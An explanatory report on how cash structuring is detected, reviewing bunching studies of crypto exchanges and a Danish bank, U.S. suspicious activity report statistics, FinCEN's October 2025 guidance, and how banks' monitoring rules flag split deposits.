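*How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice* (Nershi 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported much larger estimates. It covered 23 exchanges in eight countries, took most of its results from 34 days of trades, and used 700 and 1,300 as placebo thresholds. For Bitcoin, the estimates were 5.8 in dollars, 5.3 in euros and 18.1 in yen. For Ethereum traded in yen, the estimate was 17.9, while the published version found no excess. The two versions differ in their exchanges, dates and calculations, so the numbers are not directly comparable,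 but the disappearance of the Ethereum-yen excess is a reason to be cautious about the size of the other estimates.

In a 2020 draft, Nershi used Coinsbit as the example of an exchange with no bunching and Gemini as the example of clear bunching, with an estimate of 6.38. Nershi later removed Coinsbit from the sample because its trades looked fabricated. Gemini is a New York company, so its result conflicts with the published version's prediction that American exchanges would show no bunching because they had to check every customer. American exchanges as a group showed no significant excess in either version, but Nershi had already found this in the draft, so the published prediction was made after the result was known.

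The draft also contains some of the best evidence against a round-number explanation. Extstock, a British exchange, applied its check at 1,000 euros, whatever currency the customer received. People who sold Ethereum for dollars there clustered around $1,115, which isn't a round number but was just below the value of 1,000 euros. Trades of Ethereum for Bitcoin, which were exempt from the check, showed no such cluster. Part of the dollar cluster came from sales of round quantities of Ethereum, so coincidence can't be ruled out at this exchange.

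Nershi tested the idea more widely by following fixed quantities of cryptocurrency as exchange rates moved. For example, a sale of 0.1 Bitcoin for dollars might be worth less than 1,000 euros one hour and more the next only because the euro had moved against the dollar. When a quantity crossed the threshold, its share of hourly trades fell by 1.8 percentage points on the one Chinese exchange, 0.4 points on Japanese exchanges and 0.04 points on Estonian ones. The share also fell by 0.2 points on an American exchange. The published version omits this test, although a threshold that moves with the exchange rate is much harder to confuse with traders' preference for particular amounts.

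The evidence as a whole makes it likely that some customers kept their trades below the threshold because of the check, but the number who did so is much less certain.

Because the excess persisted, Nershi also concludes that the exchanges failed to look for suspicious patterns as the rules required. The data supports this conclusion less well. An exchange could have noticed a customer's repeated $950 trades, checked the customer's identity and reported the matter to the authorities, and those trades would still be in the count. Two months is also a short time to judge how exchanges responded to a new rule.

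Nershi proposes checking customers at random, with a probability that depends on the size of the trade, so that people could no longer evade checks just by staying under a known threshold. If an exchange checked 5 percent of trades of around $950, someone who made one such trade would probably escape a check, but someone who moved $95,000 in a hundred of them would have a 99.4 percent chance of being checked at least once.

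### A Danish bank's secret thresholds

Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for bunching below the confidential alert thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients that employs Jensen. They tested whether the thresholds had leaked and customers were splitting larger transactions to stay below them. Banks have reason to worry about such leaks because employees have sometimes helped criminals launder money.

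Their method works with the logarithm of each amount. For a transaction of size t and an alert threshold T, they calculate

z = ln(t) − ln(T)

so that a transaction exactly at the threshold has z = 0. Bins of equal width in z cover equal ratios of money instead of equal sums. This suits bank transactions, which range from tiny to very large and roughly follow a bell curve once converted to logarithms.

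They then fit a polynomial to the share of transactions in each bin, leaving out one bin below the threshold and between one and three bins above it. The final estimate adds two quantities:

ζ = (excess share below the threshold) + (missing share above it)

Both are percentages of all transactions. To allow for chance, the researchers resample the data 10,000 times and recalculate ζ each time. They report splitting only if at least 95 percent of those values are above zero.

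In the simulated data described below, the formula for bin width makes each bin span roughly a factor of two. If the threshold were $10,000, the bin below it would run from about $5,000 to $10,000. Unlike Nershi's narrow window, this bin would include both deposits if someone split $10,800 into two of $5,400. The drawback is that a small cluster at $9,900 would be mixed in with a great many ordinary transactions.

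Jensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial transactions, so that they knew how much structuring the data contained. They generated sets of 50,000 and 250,000 transactions, modelled on two types of transaction at the bank. Then they split a small fraction of the transactions into several equal pieces, each in the bin just below the threshold, and checked whether the method detected the splitting. They ran two versions of the test on the smaller set and three on the larger, varying the number of excluded bins above the threshold.

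| Share of transactions split | 50,000 transactions | 250,000 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | No false alarm | No false alarm |
| 0.1% | 49 became 106; missed in both versions | 249 became 554; found in two of three versions |
| 0.5% | 249 became 534; found in both versions | 1,247 became 2,807; found in all three versions |

This sensitivity is impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. The artificial amounts followed a smooth bell curve by design, and every split piece landed in the one bin that the method checks for an excess. The method would miss someone who split money into pieces a quarter the size of the threshold. Jensen and colleagues recommend that any bank using the method run simulations fitted to its own data.

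They then applied it to real transactions from 2019, about 50,000 of one type and 250,000 of the other. They did not disclose the types, to keep the thresholds secret, so the data may not involve cash at all. They found no significant sign of splitting in any version of the test.

The null result is more convincing for the larger dataset. Its estimates at the real threshold ranged from −0.46 to 0.12 percent, while simulations that split 0.5 percent of transactions produced estimates of 1.25 to 1.88 percent. Splitting on that scale would probably have stood out, but splitting 0.1 percent of transactions might not have.

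For the smaller dataset, the estimates were −0.97 and −3.22 percent. A negative value means fewer transactions below the threshold, or more above it, than the curve predicts. Splitting can't explain that, so the curve must fit these transactions poorly. The error is also larger than the effect the method is supposed to detect. In the simulation, splitting 0.5 percent of transactions raised the corresponding estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. If the real data contained the same amount of splitting, it would have raised the estimate from about −4.7 to −3.22 percent, leaving it negative.

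Jensen and colleagues could run a second test on this type of transaction because the bank stopped using its alert threshold at some point in 2020 or 2021. If customers had been splitting transactions to stay below the threshold, the amounts should have changed afterwards. The researchers compared the last month under the threshold with the same month a year later, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The p-value was 0.26, so a gap at least that wide would be common even if nothing had changed. Two months of data also showed no significant difference. Longer periods did show a difference, which the researchers attribute to Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown.

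This test adds little, because it could detect only a large change. At 50,000 transactions a year, one month has about 4,200. With two samples of that size, the gap must reach about 3 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level. Splitting 0.5 percent of transactions, as in the simulation, would produce a gap of only about half a point. Customers who had learned the old threshold might also have kept splitting if they didn't know it was gone, just as firms in Delhi kept bunching in the last year of each filing threshold.

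### A public line and a secret one

Nershi found bunching and Jensen and colleagues did not, but the results are compatible because the 1,000 threshold was public and Spar Nord's thresholds were secret. We should expect no bunching at the bank unless its thresholds leaked, even if many customers wanted to avoid an alert. The Danish result therefore doesn't show that bank customers ignore thresholds they know about.

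Spar Nord had other rules and models that could flag transactions below the Danish thresholds, and it did not flag every transaction above them. A customer who knew the thresholds would therefore have gained less by staying below them than an exchange customer who avoided the check entirely.

The difference in method matters less than it might seem, at least for the larger Danish dataset. Suppose Spar Nord's customers had responded about as strongly as most of Nershi's groups, with an excess of two or three bins in the fifty around the threshold. Under the distribution Jensen and colleagues used for their larger simulation, the excess would be about 0.3 percent of all transactions, close to the smallest signal their method could find. They would probably have missed it in the smaller dataset.

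The American $10,000 threshold is public, like the exchanges' threshold and unlike the Danish one. Nershi expects thresholds in banking to produce bunching too. That is a reasonable guess, but the amount of bunching could differ between cash deposits and cryptocurrency trades. It could be smaller for cash because splitting a deposit to avoid a report is a federal crime and can take several trips to a bank, while splitting a trade takes a few clicks. It could be larger because each deposit over $10,000 brings a new CTR, so a customer who dislikes the reports has a reason to stay below the threshold every time, while an exchange customer has to pass the identity check only once.

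Neither study shows who split transactions or why. Nershi's records have no names, so a hundred trades of $950 could come from one person splitting $95,000 or from a hundred people who each decided to sell a little less than planned, which would not be splitting. Nershi also points out that people may avoid an identity check for privacy, with no crime to hide. Spar Nord knows its customers, but the test Jensen and colleagues designed uses only the amounts. If the test had found an excess, the bank would have learned that its threshold had probably leaked, but it would still have had to check individual accounts to find out who was using that information.

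## What counts of suspicious activity reports show

About a quarter of the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that American financial institutions file cite structuring. The cryptocurrency and Danish studies used data on transaction amounts, which could not be used to identify the customers who had split them. A SAR is filed after someone has looked at a particular customer and suspected evasion. But the published counts leave out the amounts, so they can't be used to check whether transactions bunch just below $10,000. The counts also rise and fall with how hard institutions look for structuring.

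### How often reports cite structuring

FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, the source of the latest full-year figures, reports that financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the twelve months to September 2025, and that 1.25 million of them cited structuring. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs), about 17 for every SAR that cited structuring. The table compares these figures with those in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024). The 2023 figures for each type of institution come from Brasseur (2024).

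| SARs | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.6 million | 4.8 million | +4% |
| From banks, savings associations and credit unions | 2.5 million | 2.8 million | +12% |
| From money services businesses | Nearly 1.5 million | 1.26 million | About −16% |
| Citing fraud | 1.75 million | 1.8 million | +3% |
| Citing money laundering | 1.63 million | 2 million | +23% |
| Citing structuring | 1.32 million | 1.25 million | −5% |
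| Citing other suspicious activity | 3.17 million | 3.2 million | +1% |

The category counts add up to far more than the number of reports because one SAR can cite several categories. In fiscal 2023, the average report cited about 1.8. Structuring appeared in 29 percent of that year's reports but made up only 16 percent of all the categories cited. The second figure would fall if institutions started citing more categories per report, even if they reported structuring as often as before.

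This makes the most detailed figures for banks hard to read. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) lists the top categories in the 2.193 million reports that banks, savings associations and credit unions filed in calendar 2025:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Suspicion about the source of funds | 9.08% |
| No clear business reason or legal purpose | 9.04% |
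| Transactions below the CTR threshold | 8.65% |
| Wire and other electronic transfers that looked suspicious | 8.15% |
| Check fraud | 7.46% |

Forvis Mazars does not say what its percentages are shares of. If they were shares of reports, banks would have filed about 164,000 reports of check fraud. But American Banker's *Fraud and scams plateaued but got more expensive in 2024* gives a figure of more than 500,000 for the previous year, and a fall of two-thirds in one year is hard to believe. The percentages are more likely shares of all the boxes that banks ticked. If so, banks ticked "below the CTR threshold" 16 percent more often than check fraud. If they filed between 375,000 and 500,000 check fraud reports in 2025, they ticked the CTR box on roughly 435,000 to 580,000 reports, or 20 to 26 percent of all the reports they filed.

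Forvis Mazars also gives a total of 4.105 million SARs for calendar 2025, well below the 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The two periods share nine months, so timing is unlikely to explain the gap. The totals differed similarly a year earlier, at about 3.8 million for the calendar year and 4.7 million for the fiscal year. The two series must count reports differently, so comparing the fiscal 2025 total with the calendar 2025 total would wrongly suggest a 14 percent drop.

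Money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, file a large share of structuring reports. In *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash*, Moyara Ruehsen and Phil Murphy found that these businesses had filed more structuring reports than banks over ten years and were on course to file about 600,000 in 2023. That would be around 40 percent of everything they reported that year. Banks, casinos and all other filers would submit about 700,000, or 23 percent of their own reports. Both percentages are rough because they mix fiscal and calendar years.

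Money services businesses, rather than banks, may account for most of the small decline in structuring reports since 2023. If these businesses' structuring reports fell by the same proportion as their other reports, they would have filed nearly 100,000 fewer, more than the whole national decline of about 66,000.

Money services businesses also often suspect customers of structuring to avoid recordkeeping. Federal rules require these businesses to record customers' details for some transactions too small for a CTR. Customers may split a transfer to avoid this, so the amounts may be far below $10,000. In an August 2026 analysis of reports on suspected human smuggling, FinCEN noted that money services businesses described structuring to avoid recordkeeping as well as reporting.

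### What a ticked box means

Ruehsen and Murphy counted a report as structuring-related if the institution had ticked any of these boxes:

- Transactions below the CTR threshold
- Transactions below a Bank Secrecy Act recordkeeping threshold
- Customer alters or cancels a transaction to avoid a CTR
- Customer alters or cancels a transaction to avoid recordkeeping
- Suspicious inquiry by a customer about the reporting or recordkeeping rules
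- Other structuring

A tick shows that the institution suspected structuring and reported that suspicion to FinCEN, but not that the customer meant to evade a report, which a prosecutor would have to prove, or even that anyone split a sum of money. A customer might prompt a tick just by asking a teller how much cash triggers the form. The first box comes closest to the pattern that bunching estimation is used to detect, but it covers repeated deposits of $4,000 as well as deposits of $9,900.

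The number of reports also differs from the number of customers reported. Since 2000, FinCEN has suggested that institutions report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. A shopkeeper who made $9,000 deposits all year could therefore account for three or four SARs from one bank, and more if a second bank also filed. But a single report can cover dozens of deposits.

### The rise in 2020

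Ruehsen and Murphy used these counts to study what happened to criminals' cash in the pandemic. A drug dealer working with a restaurant owner can mix drug money into the restaurant's takings, which is called commingling. The restaurant has a good reason to deposit a lot of cash, so nobody needs to split it into smaller deposits. Ruehsen and Murphy reasoned that when restaurants and concert venues closed in spring 2020, launderers lost this cover and had to make smaller deposits through other accounts, which banks notice more easily.

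If so, structuring reports should have risen soon after the closures. The two researchers used two methods to look for a lasting change in monthly counts from 2014 to 2023.

The first was a changepoint test, which looks for a single shift in the average. It takes the difference between each month's count and the average for the whole period, and keeps a running total:

Sₜ = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (xₜ − x̄)

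Here xₜ is the count in month t and x̄ is the overall average. Suppose banks file 30,000 reports a month for six years and then 45,000 a month for three, so x̄ is 35,000. The running total falls by 5,000 a month for six years, to −360,000, then climbs by 10,000 a month back to zero. Its lowest point marks the month of the change. If the average had never shifted, the total would have stayed much closer to zero.

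The second method, regime detection, treats each month as belonging to one of several hidden states, each with its own typical number of reports. It estimates the states and the probability that the series was in each of them in a given month. Ruehsen and Murphy compared different numbers of states using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. Two states scored best for both banks and money services businesses, which supported the assumption of a single change.

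For money services businesses, the changepoint test and regime detection both placed the change in June 2020. For banks, the changepoint test placed it in August, but Ruehsen and Murphy concluded that the rise began in April, when the raw counts jumped and regime detection also showed a disturbance. On average, banks filed 53 percent more structuring reports a year in 2021–2023 than in 2014–2019. Seasonal variation does not explain the change, since the only regular pattern was a dip in February, a short month.

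Casinos also seem to fit the explanation. They filed fewer SARs of all kinds while they were closed, but by 2023 state-licensed casinos were on course to file 23 percent more than in 2019, and tribal casinos 69 percent more. Ruehsen and Murphy suggest that launderers who could no longer use restaurants took some of their cash to casinos, though they acknowledge that regulators had also been pressing casinos to report more.

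### Other explanations for the rise

Some of the 53 percent increase probably reflects growth that began before the pandemic. Banks filed about 840,000 SARs in 2014 and more than 1.1 million in 2019, according to *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues. If structuring reports grew too, a comparison with the 2014–2019 average would overstate the effect of 2020. Neither test allows for steady growth, which can also produce a changepoint. But that changepoint would normally fall near the middle of the period, in late 2018, so something does seem to have happened in 2020.

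Some honest businesses may have begun depositing less than $10,000 at a time because their sales fell. A restaurant that used to deposit $12,000 a week might have deposited $8,000 once it served only takeaway meals. A bank used to filing a CTR on this customer every week could mistake a sudden run of deposits below $10,000 for structuring. This would explain the timing at least as well as commingling does. Ruehsen and Murphy allow about a month between activity and filing for casinos. With that lag, reports filed in April reflect activity in March, and most businesses did not close until the second half of that month. For commingling to explain those reports, launderers would have had to change their methods, and banks to notice, within weeks.

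Fraud could have contributed too. Reports of fraud surged during the pandemic, and a person who stole relief money and withdrew it $9,000 at a time would give a bank reason to tick both fraud and structuring on its report. That would be real structuring, but unrelated to restaurant closures.

Ruehsen and Murphy accept that some institutions looked harder for suspicious activity, but doubt that better detection alone could account for a 53 percent increase. Such an increase may not require thousands of banks to change at once, however, because a few institutions file a large share of the reports. According to FinCEN, ten institutions filed about 48 percent of all SARs in fiscal 2023, an average of some 220,000 each, so new software or a lower alert threshold at a few of them could move the national total.

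Reports filed after 2020 don't settle the matter. Structuring reports from money services businesses peaked in 2021 and then fell back to their 2020 level, possibly because launderers returned to reopened restaurants. Reports from banks stayed high. Ruehsen and Murphy suggest that some cash businesses closed for good and that others now take more electronic payments, but a permanent change in how banks monitor accounts would also keep their reports high.

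Comparing counties would be a stronger test. Gao and colleagues obtained SAR counts by county, and some parts of the country kept restaurants closed much longer than others. If commingling explains the rise, structuring reports should have risen more where closures lasted longer. The rise is well established, but commingling remains a plausible guess until someone makes this comparison.

### How inspections change the count

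A study from Italy gives some idea of how much reporting can change when banks' customers have not. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examined 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. The authorities inspected 325 of them in those years and took disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine, after 192 inspections.

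Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before the inspection and 40 afterwards. Some of that increase might have happened without an inspection, so Gara and colleagues compared it with the change at uninspected banks, a method called difference-in-differences. They gave more weight to uninspected banks that were similar to the inspected ones in size, region and past reporting.

On this measure, an inspection led to about 3.6 extra reports per quarter, or 18 percent of the average for all banks. Almost all of the increase came from banks that the authorities disciplined. An inspection without further action added about 1.2 reports, too few to distinguish from chance, while disciplinary action added another 4.1. Larger banks responded more than smaller ones.

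The extra reports were about as good as the old ones, judging by the risk ratings that Italy's financial intelligence unit, the counterpart of FinCEN, gives each report it receives. Reports it rated low-risk rose by 1.6 a quarter and those it rated high-risk by 1.7, so the high-risk share did not change significantly. But the banks themselves rated 2.2 more reports a quarter as high-risk and only 0.5 more as low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either believed they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to give that impression.

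The authorities did not choose banks for inspection at random, so the estimate depends on the comparison group being a good match. Reporting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which supports the comparison. The study also covers reports of every kind of suspicion, and reports of structuring may respond differently to inspections.

With those reservations, the Italian figures offer some support for Ruehsen and Murphy. Even at a disciplined bank, reports rose by about 5.2 a quarter, or 26 percent of the average, which is about half the American rise of 53 percent. Supervision alone could have produced the American rise only if it had tightened sharply across most of the industry or at its biggest filers. But an effect of 18 to 26 percent is far larger than the 5 percent decline in American structuring reports since 2023, so that decline is very weak evidence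 of how much structuring customers do.

### Banks that attract suspicious customers

A bank can also file more reports because it is less strict. Gao and colleagues assume that criminals choose their banks and can learn which ones ask few questions. In their model, a bank gets clear information about some of its risky customers and none about the rest. Strict and lax banks both report the customers they know to be criminals, but strict banks also report everyone they are unsure about.

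The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work. Half of the risky customers are launderers, and each bank gets clear information about 40 percent of them.

| | Strict bank | Lax bank |
|---|---|---|
| Risky customers | 100 | 500 |
| Launderers among them | 50 | 250 |
| Reports filed | 80 | 100 |
| Launderers not reported | 0 | 150 |

The lax bank files more reports because it attracts so many more launderers. If it had attracted only 300 risky customers, it would have filed 60 reports, fewer than the strict bank. The model allows either result, so Gao and colleagues used data to see which was more common.

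They used FinCEN's counts of money laundering reports from banks in each county, adjusted for population. They expected banks to be laxer where competition was fierce or profits were low, since those banks need the business. The comparisons looked at changes within a county over time, relative to other counties in the same state and year:

- Counties where a few banks held more of the deposits or branches, and competition was therefore weaker, had 11 to 16 percent fewer reports for each standard deviation of difference.
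- A one-standard-deviation increase in banks' net interest margin, a measure of profit on lending, went with about 4 percent fewer reports.
- The same increase in their equity, the cushion that absorbs losses, also went with about 4 percent fewer.

Because low profits might go together with high local crime, Gao and colleagues used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to some banks. Those banks also had branches in distant counties with no gas. Reports fell in counties whose banks had gained more from the boom. The drop remained after they accounted for SARs from casinos and money services businesses, which should also reflect local crime.

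The evidence that bank finances affect SAR counts is fairly good, but laxity is harder to establish. Gao and colleagues did not observe how strict any bank was. They inferred it from a statistical model, and the county data did not identify which bank had filed which report. They considered whether weak banks might instead file too many reports to protect themselves from fines, but rejected this because banks with more reports were also more likely to be penalised later for money laundering violations. The Italian study suggests that this link could also arise because banks may file more reports once they know regulators are investigating them, well before any penalty.

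The study covers money laundering reports in general, not structuring reports specifically, but it is still a reason not to rank banks or counties by their SAR counts. A high count might result from careful staff, nervous managers or many criminal customers.

### The October 2025 guidance

Regulators have since tried to discourage unnecessary reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other federal agencies published answers to common questions about SARs. In the first answer, they confirmed that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR.

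In another answer, about repeat reports, the agencies said that institutions need not conduct a separate review of a customer after filing a SAR and may rely on their normal monitoring to detect further activity. Many institutions had treated FinCEN's 90-day suggestion as requiring such a review after every SAR. The agencies also said that a bank need not document a decision not to file, which removes one reason to file when in doubt.

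According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the guidance was meant to help institutions cut unnecessary filings and focus on cases more useful to law enforcement. But it did not change the law, and the answer about amounts was hardly new, since the manual for bank examiners already warned against assuming that two deposits of $9,900 are structuring. KPMG noted that regulators had not yet updated that manual with the new answers, so a bank that expected its examiners to follow the old text had reason to keep filing as before.

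No published figures yet appear to show whether structuring reports fell in 2026. FinCEN's fiscal 2025 totals end nine days before the guidance came out, and the calendar 2025 figures cover less than three months after it. Banks filed a record number of SARs in calendar 2025, and "below the CTR threshold" was still among their top three categories, but most of those reports came before the guidance.

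If structuring reports turn out to have fallen, the counts for other categories will help explain why. Fewer repeat reports would also lower the counts for fraud and money laundering, because the 90-day suggestion applied to all continuing activity. A fall in structuring reports alone would suggest that banks had stopped treating an amount near $10,000 as enough reason to file. Either pattern could occur even if just as many customers were splitting their cash.

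## How banks' systems look for split deposits

Banks look for split deposits mainly with software that checks transactions against written rules. The rules largely determine which customers an employee ever reviews, so they affect how many suspicious activity reports (SARs) a bank files. Banks keep their settings confidential, but companies that sell monitoring software describe the rules in their products, and Bank of America has patented a statistical method. Newer systems learn from past cases or use the links between accounts.

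### The parts of a rule

The software company Oracle sells monitoring systems to banks. Its *Evaluating and Improving Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2023) describes monitoring rules, which the industry calls scenarios, as simple if-else statements that raise an alert if certain quantities exceed certain limits.

Oracle's *Supported Scenarios (System Recommended Thresholds)* lists one scenario called "Structuring - Avoidance of Reporting Thresholds". It counts transactions just below a reporting threshold over a chosen period. Another adds up a customer's cash, typically over two weeks or 30 days, and includes smaller deposits that together reach a significant amount. Oracle does not publish dollar settings for either. A bank that combined the two ideas could write a rule like this, with invented numbers:

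| Part of the rule | Example setting |
|---|---|
| Amount band | Cash deposits from $8,000 to $10,000 |
| Minimum count | 3 deposits |
| Minimum total | More than $25,000 |
| Lookback window | 10 days |
| Unit over which deposits are added | Household, at all branches |

The software would raise an alert for a household if

N ≥ 3 and S > $25,000

where N is the number of deposits in the band that the household made in the last ten days and S is their sum.

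Each setting involves a compromise. A band that starts at $8,000 misses the man in FinCEN's pamphlet who used $6,000 in cash at a time. Starting it at $5,000 includes him but also many more ordinary deposits. The scenario that adds up cash without any band would find him better, since four payments of $6,000 come to $24,000.

The lookback window has a similar effect. A shop that deposits $9,000 once a week can have at most two deposits in any ten days, so it never meets the minimum count. With a 30-day window, the shop would have four or five, and the bank would get an alert about it every month unless the bank also raised the other limits.

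Banks can run the structuring scenario on several reporting thresholds at once, which is useful because $10,000 is not the only amount that matters. According to the FFIEC, customers who buy money orders with cash may keep each purchase below $3,000 to avoid showing identification. Oracle also has a scenario that flags an unusual share of round amounts, but it covers only electronic transfers and instruments such as money orders. A similar rule for cash deposits would probably produce many useless alerts because round sums are so common in cash.

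### One rule, two customers

Suppose a restaurant deposits its cash takings twice a week. The boat seller from the earlier example, who has an office job, deposits $27,000 over three days, with the last $9,000 going into a spouse's account.

| Day | Restaurant | Boat seller |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | $9,420 at Main Street | $9,000 at Main Street |
| Tuesday | | $9,000 at the airport branch |
| Wednesday | | $9,000 at Riverside, into the spouse's account |
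| Thursday | $8,310 at Main Street | |
| Next Monday | $9,780 at Main Street | |
| Total | $27,510 | $27,000 |

Both trigger the rule. Each has three deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days, and each total is above $25,000.

The bank flagged the seller because it added up deposits by household. If it had added them up by customer, the seller would have had only two deposits, totaling $18,000, and only the restaurant would have triggered an alert. Adding up deposits by branch would also have flagged only the restaurant.

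The deposits alone give an analyst little reason to treat the two customers differently. Other information in the bank's records does:

| | Restaurant | Boat seller |
|---|---|---|
| History | Two similar deposits a week for four years, and a few above $10,000 | No cash deposit above $500 in six years |
| Similar customers | Nearby restaurants deposit $12,000 to $20,000 in cash a week | Few office workers deposit much cash |
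| Branches | Always the nearest one | Three in three days |
| Amounts | Different each time | Identical |
| Linked accounts | Regular payments to food suppliers and staff | A spouse who received part of the money |

Software can make some of these comparisons before anyone opens the alert. Oracle's list includes scenarios for activity well above a customer's previous monthly average, activity that differs from what the customer told the bank to expect, and repeated deposits of similar amounts. One scenario compares the money coming into a customer's accounts with the customer's monthly income. If the boat seller earns $5,000 a month, the $18,000 that went into the seller's own account is 3.6 times the seller's monthly income.

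The seller might still have an innocent explanation, such as that the buyer paid in three instalments and the seller deposited each one at whichever branch was closest. The restaurant's long history doesn't clear it completely either. Roberts-Howard (2024) warns in *Structuring deposits* that a customer whose activity matches past use of the account may have been structuring all along. The owner could have spent four years holding back cash whenever the takings exceeded $10,000, although the few larger deposits make that less likely.

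### Comparing a customer with chance

A rule that sets a fixed minimum number of deposits treats three deposits the same way for every customer. In a Bank of America patent, *Transaction Range Comparison for Financial Investigation*, Kern (2013) proposes comparing each customer's deposits and withdrawals with what chance would produce.

The method counts how many transactions between $8,000 and $10,000 a customer makes each week. It then builds artificial weeks by drawing seven days at random from a larger set of transactions, and counts again. A chi-square test measures the difference:

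χ² = Σ (O − E)² ÷ E

where O is the customer's number of weeks with a given count and E is the number among the random weeks. The patent gives this example, to which the last column adds the calculation:

| Transactions in the band that week | Customer's weeks | Random weeks | (O − E)² ÷ E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 30 | 2.70 |
| 1 | 17 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5.00 |

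The sum is 10.26. With four rows, a sum above 7.81 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so the test would flag this customer's transactions as nonrandom and possibly structured. But the customer made only 27 transactions in the band, compared with 51 in the random weeks. The test measures the size of the difference between the two columns but not its direction, so it can flag someone who makes unusually few transactions near the threshold.

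The method can also flag a customer for making deposits on a regular schedule. Suppose a restaurant deposits $9,500 every Monday, so each of its 52 weeks has exactly one deposit in the band. If the bank drew random weeks from the restaurant's own records, about 18 would have no deposit, 21 would have one, 10 would have two and 3 would have more. The actual pattern is very different, but only because the restaurant goes to the bank every Monday.

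Kern's other method compares deposits in the $8,000–$10,000 band with those in the bands on either side, $6,000–$8,000 and $10,000–$12,000. This is a rough version of bunching estimation for a single customer, and it too can wrongly flag ordinary takings of about $9,500 as evasion.

The patent reports no trial of either method on real customers, and owning a patent does not mean that Bank of America used it.

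### From an alert to a report

Bank staff review the software's alerts and discard most of them. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. An analyst first uses the bank's records and public information, such as who owns a company, to rule out alerts with an ordinary explanation. Investigators then group the remaining alerts into cases, and an experienced investigator decides whether to file a SAR.

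Roberts-Howard, an investigator at the software company Abrigo, gives four examples of how an analyst might review such alerts. In one, a self-employed roofer withdrew $8,000 in cash on a Friday and $5,000 the following Tuesday. The withdrawals totalled more than $10,000, but they followed a $15,000 check from a homeowner marked "roof". The roofer also made debit card purchases near the homeowner's neighbourhood on the Saturday and the Wednesday. The analyst could reasonably conclude that the cash had paid for materials and day labour, and close the alert.

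A used-car dealer who often made cash payments just below $10,000 had a good explanation. The dealer made a payment toward a line of credit whenever someone bought a car outright with cash, and the cars on the dealer's website cost between $6,500 and $9,500. A convenience store's daily deposits sometimes approached the threshold because its takings were larger after a weekend.

The remaining customer, a produce company, withdrew $9,000 a day, supposedly to pay farm workers during the harvest. Over three months it took out $627,000, but its two currency transaction reports (CTRs) covered only $56,000. The other $571,000 equals about 63 withdrawals of $9,000, or nearly one every working day. A harvest payroll would normally vary with the number of workers. The money also came by wire from the company's account at another bank, so the analyst could not tell where it had originated. Roberts-Howard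 would investigate this customer further. The two CTRs do not rule out structuring, because most of the cash went unreported.

Customers also have practical reasons to keep cash transactions small. Some banks charge fees for large ones, some insurance policies limit how much cash a shop may hold, and some branches limit how much a customer can withdraw in a day. Roberts-Howard says analysts can rule out structuring in most apparent cases after considering such facts, but gives no figures.

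If the restaurant's records look like those in the table, the bank will probably close the alert. The analyst might ask the boat seller about the deposits, without mentioning a possible SAR, and look for evidence of instalments. If there is none, three identical deposits at three branches are enough for suspicion, and the bank should file a SAR. Even if the bank rules out structuring, FFIEC says it should still check the transactions for other suspicious activity.

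### Testing above and below the line

Banks have to set the alert thresholds in their rules with little direct evidence of who is structuring. If the thresholds are too low, analysts waste time on restaurants, and if they are too high, nobody reviews the boat seller. Banks usually adjust a threshold by testing samples from both sides of it.

With the $25,000 limit above, the bank might start with past alerts for totals between $25,000 and $30,000. If almost none led to a SAR, it could consider raising the limit. To test below the line, it would rerun the rule on old transactions with a $20,000 limit. Analysts would review a random sample of the newly flagged customers as if the alerts had been real. If several warranted a SAR, the limit was too high.

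A clean sample is less reassuring than it may seem. Suppose 2,000 households fall between $20,000 and $25,000, and analysts review 100 of them and find nothing suspicious. If 3 percent of the households were suspicious, there would be a 4.8 percent chance of a sample with none:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 3 percent, but 3 percent of 2,000 households is still 60.

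Oracle criticises how banks carry out these tests. Many banks skip the sample below the line if alerts just above it were unproductive, although a rule aimed at a rare crime may produce few good alerts at any setting. Banks tend to test limits in steps of $5,000 or $10,000 for no particular reason. They also tune each rule separately, even though several rules may flag the same customers and miss others entirely.

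Oracle also criticizes the evidence banks use to tune their rules. Banks typically use 12 to 18 months of past data and count an alert as good if it led to a SAR. But the analyst may have filed that SAR for an unrelated reason, such as a news story about the customer. If a structuring rule flags a restaurant and the analyst then finds that its owner faces fraud charges, the resulting SAR makes the rule look better at finding split deposits than it is.

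As a remedy, Oracle proposes a program that acts as a money launderer. The program learns by trial and error to move money through a simulation of the bank's rules, and the gaps it finds show the bank which limits to test. This could expose weaknesses that ordinary customer data would never reveal, but the paper gives no results from any bank. Oracle's *Threshold Recommendations for New Scenarios* claims that the company's software can suggest limits from much less than the usual 6 to 12 months of data and cut the work from days or weeks to hours. It offers no evidence that these limits are as good as those set with the usual amount of data.

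### Deposits that a bank cannot connect

A rule can add deposits together only if the bank has linked them. The boat seller triggered an alert because the bank knew that the seller and the spouse shared a household. If their surnames had differed and the spouse's account had listed an old address, the software might have treated them as unrelated customers.

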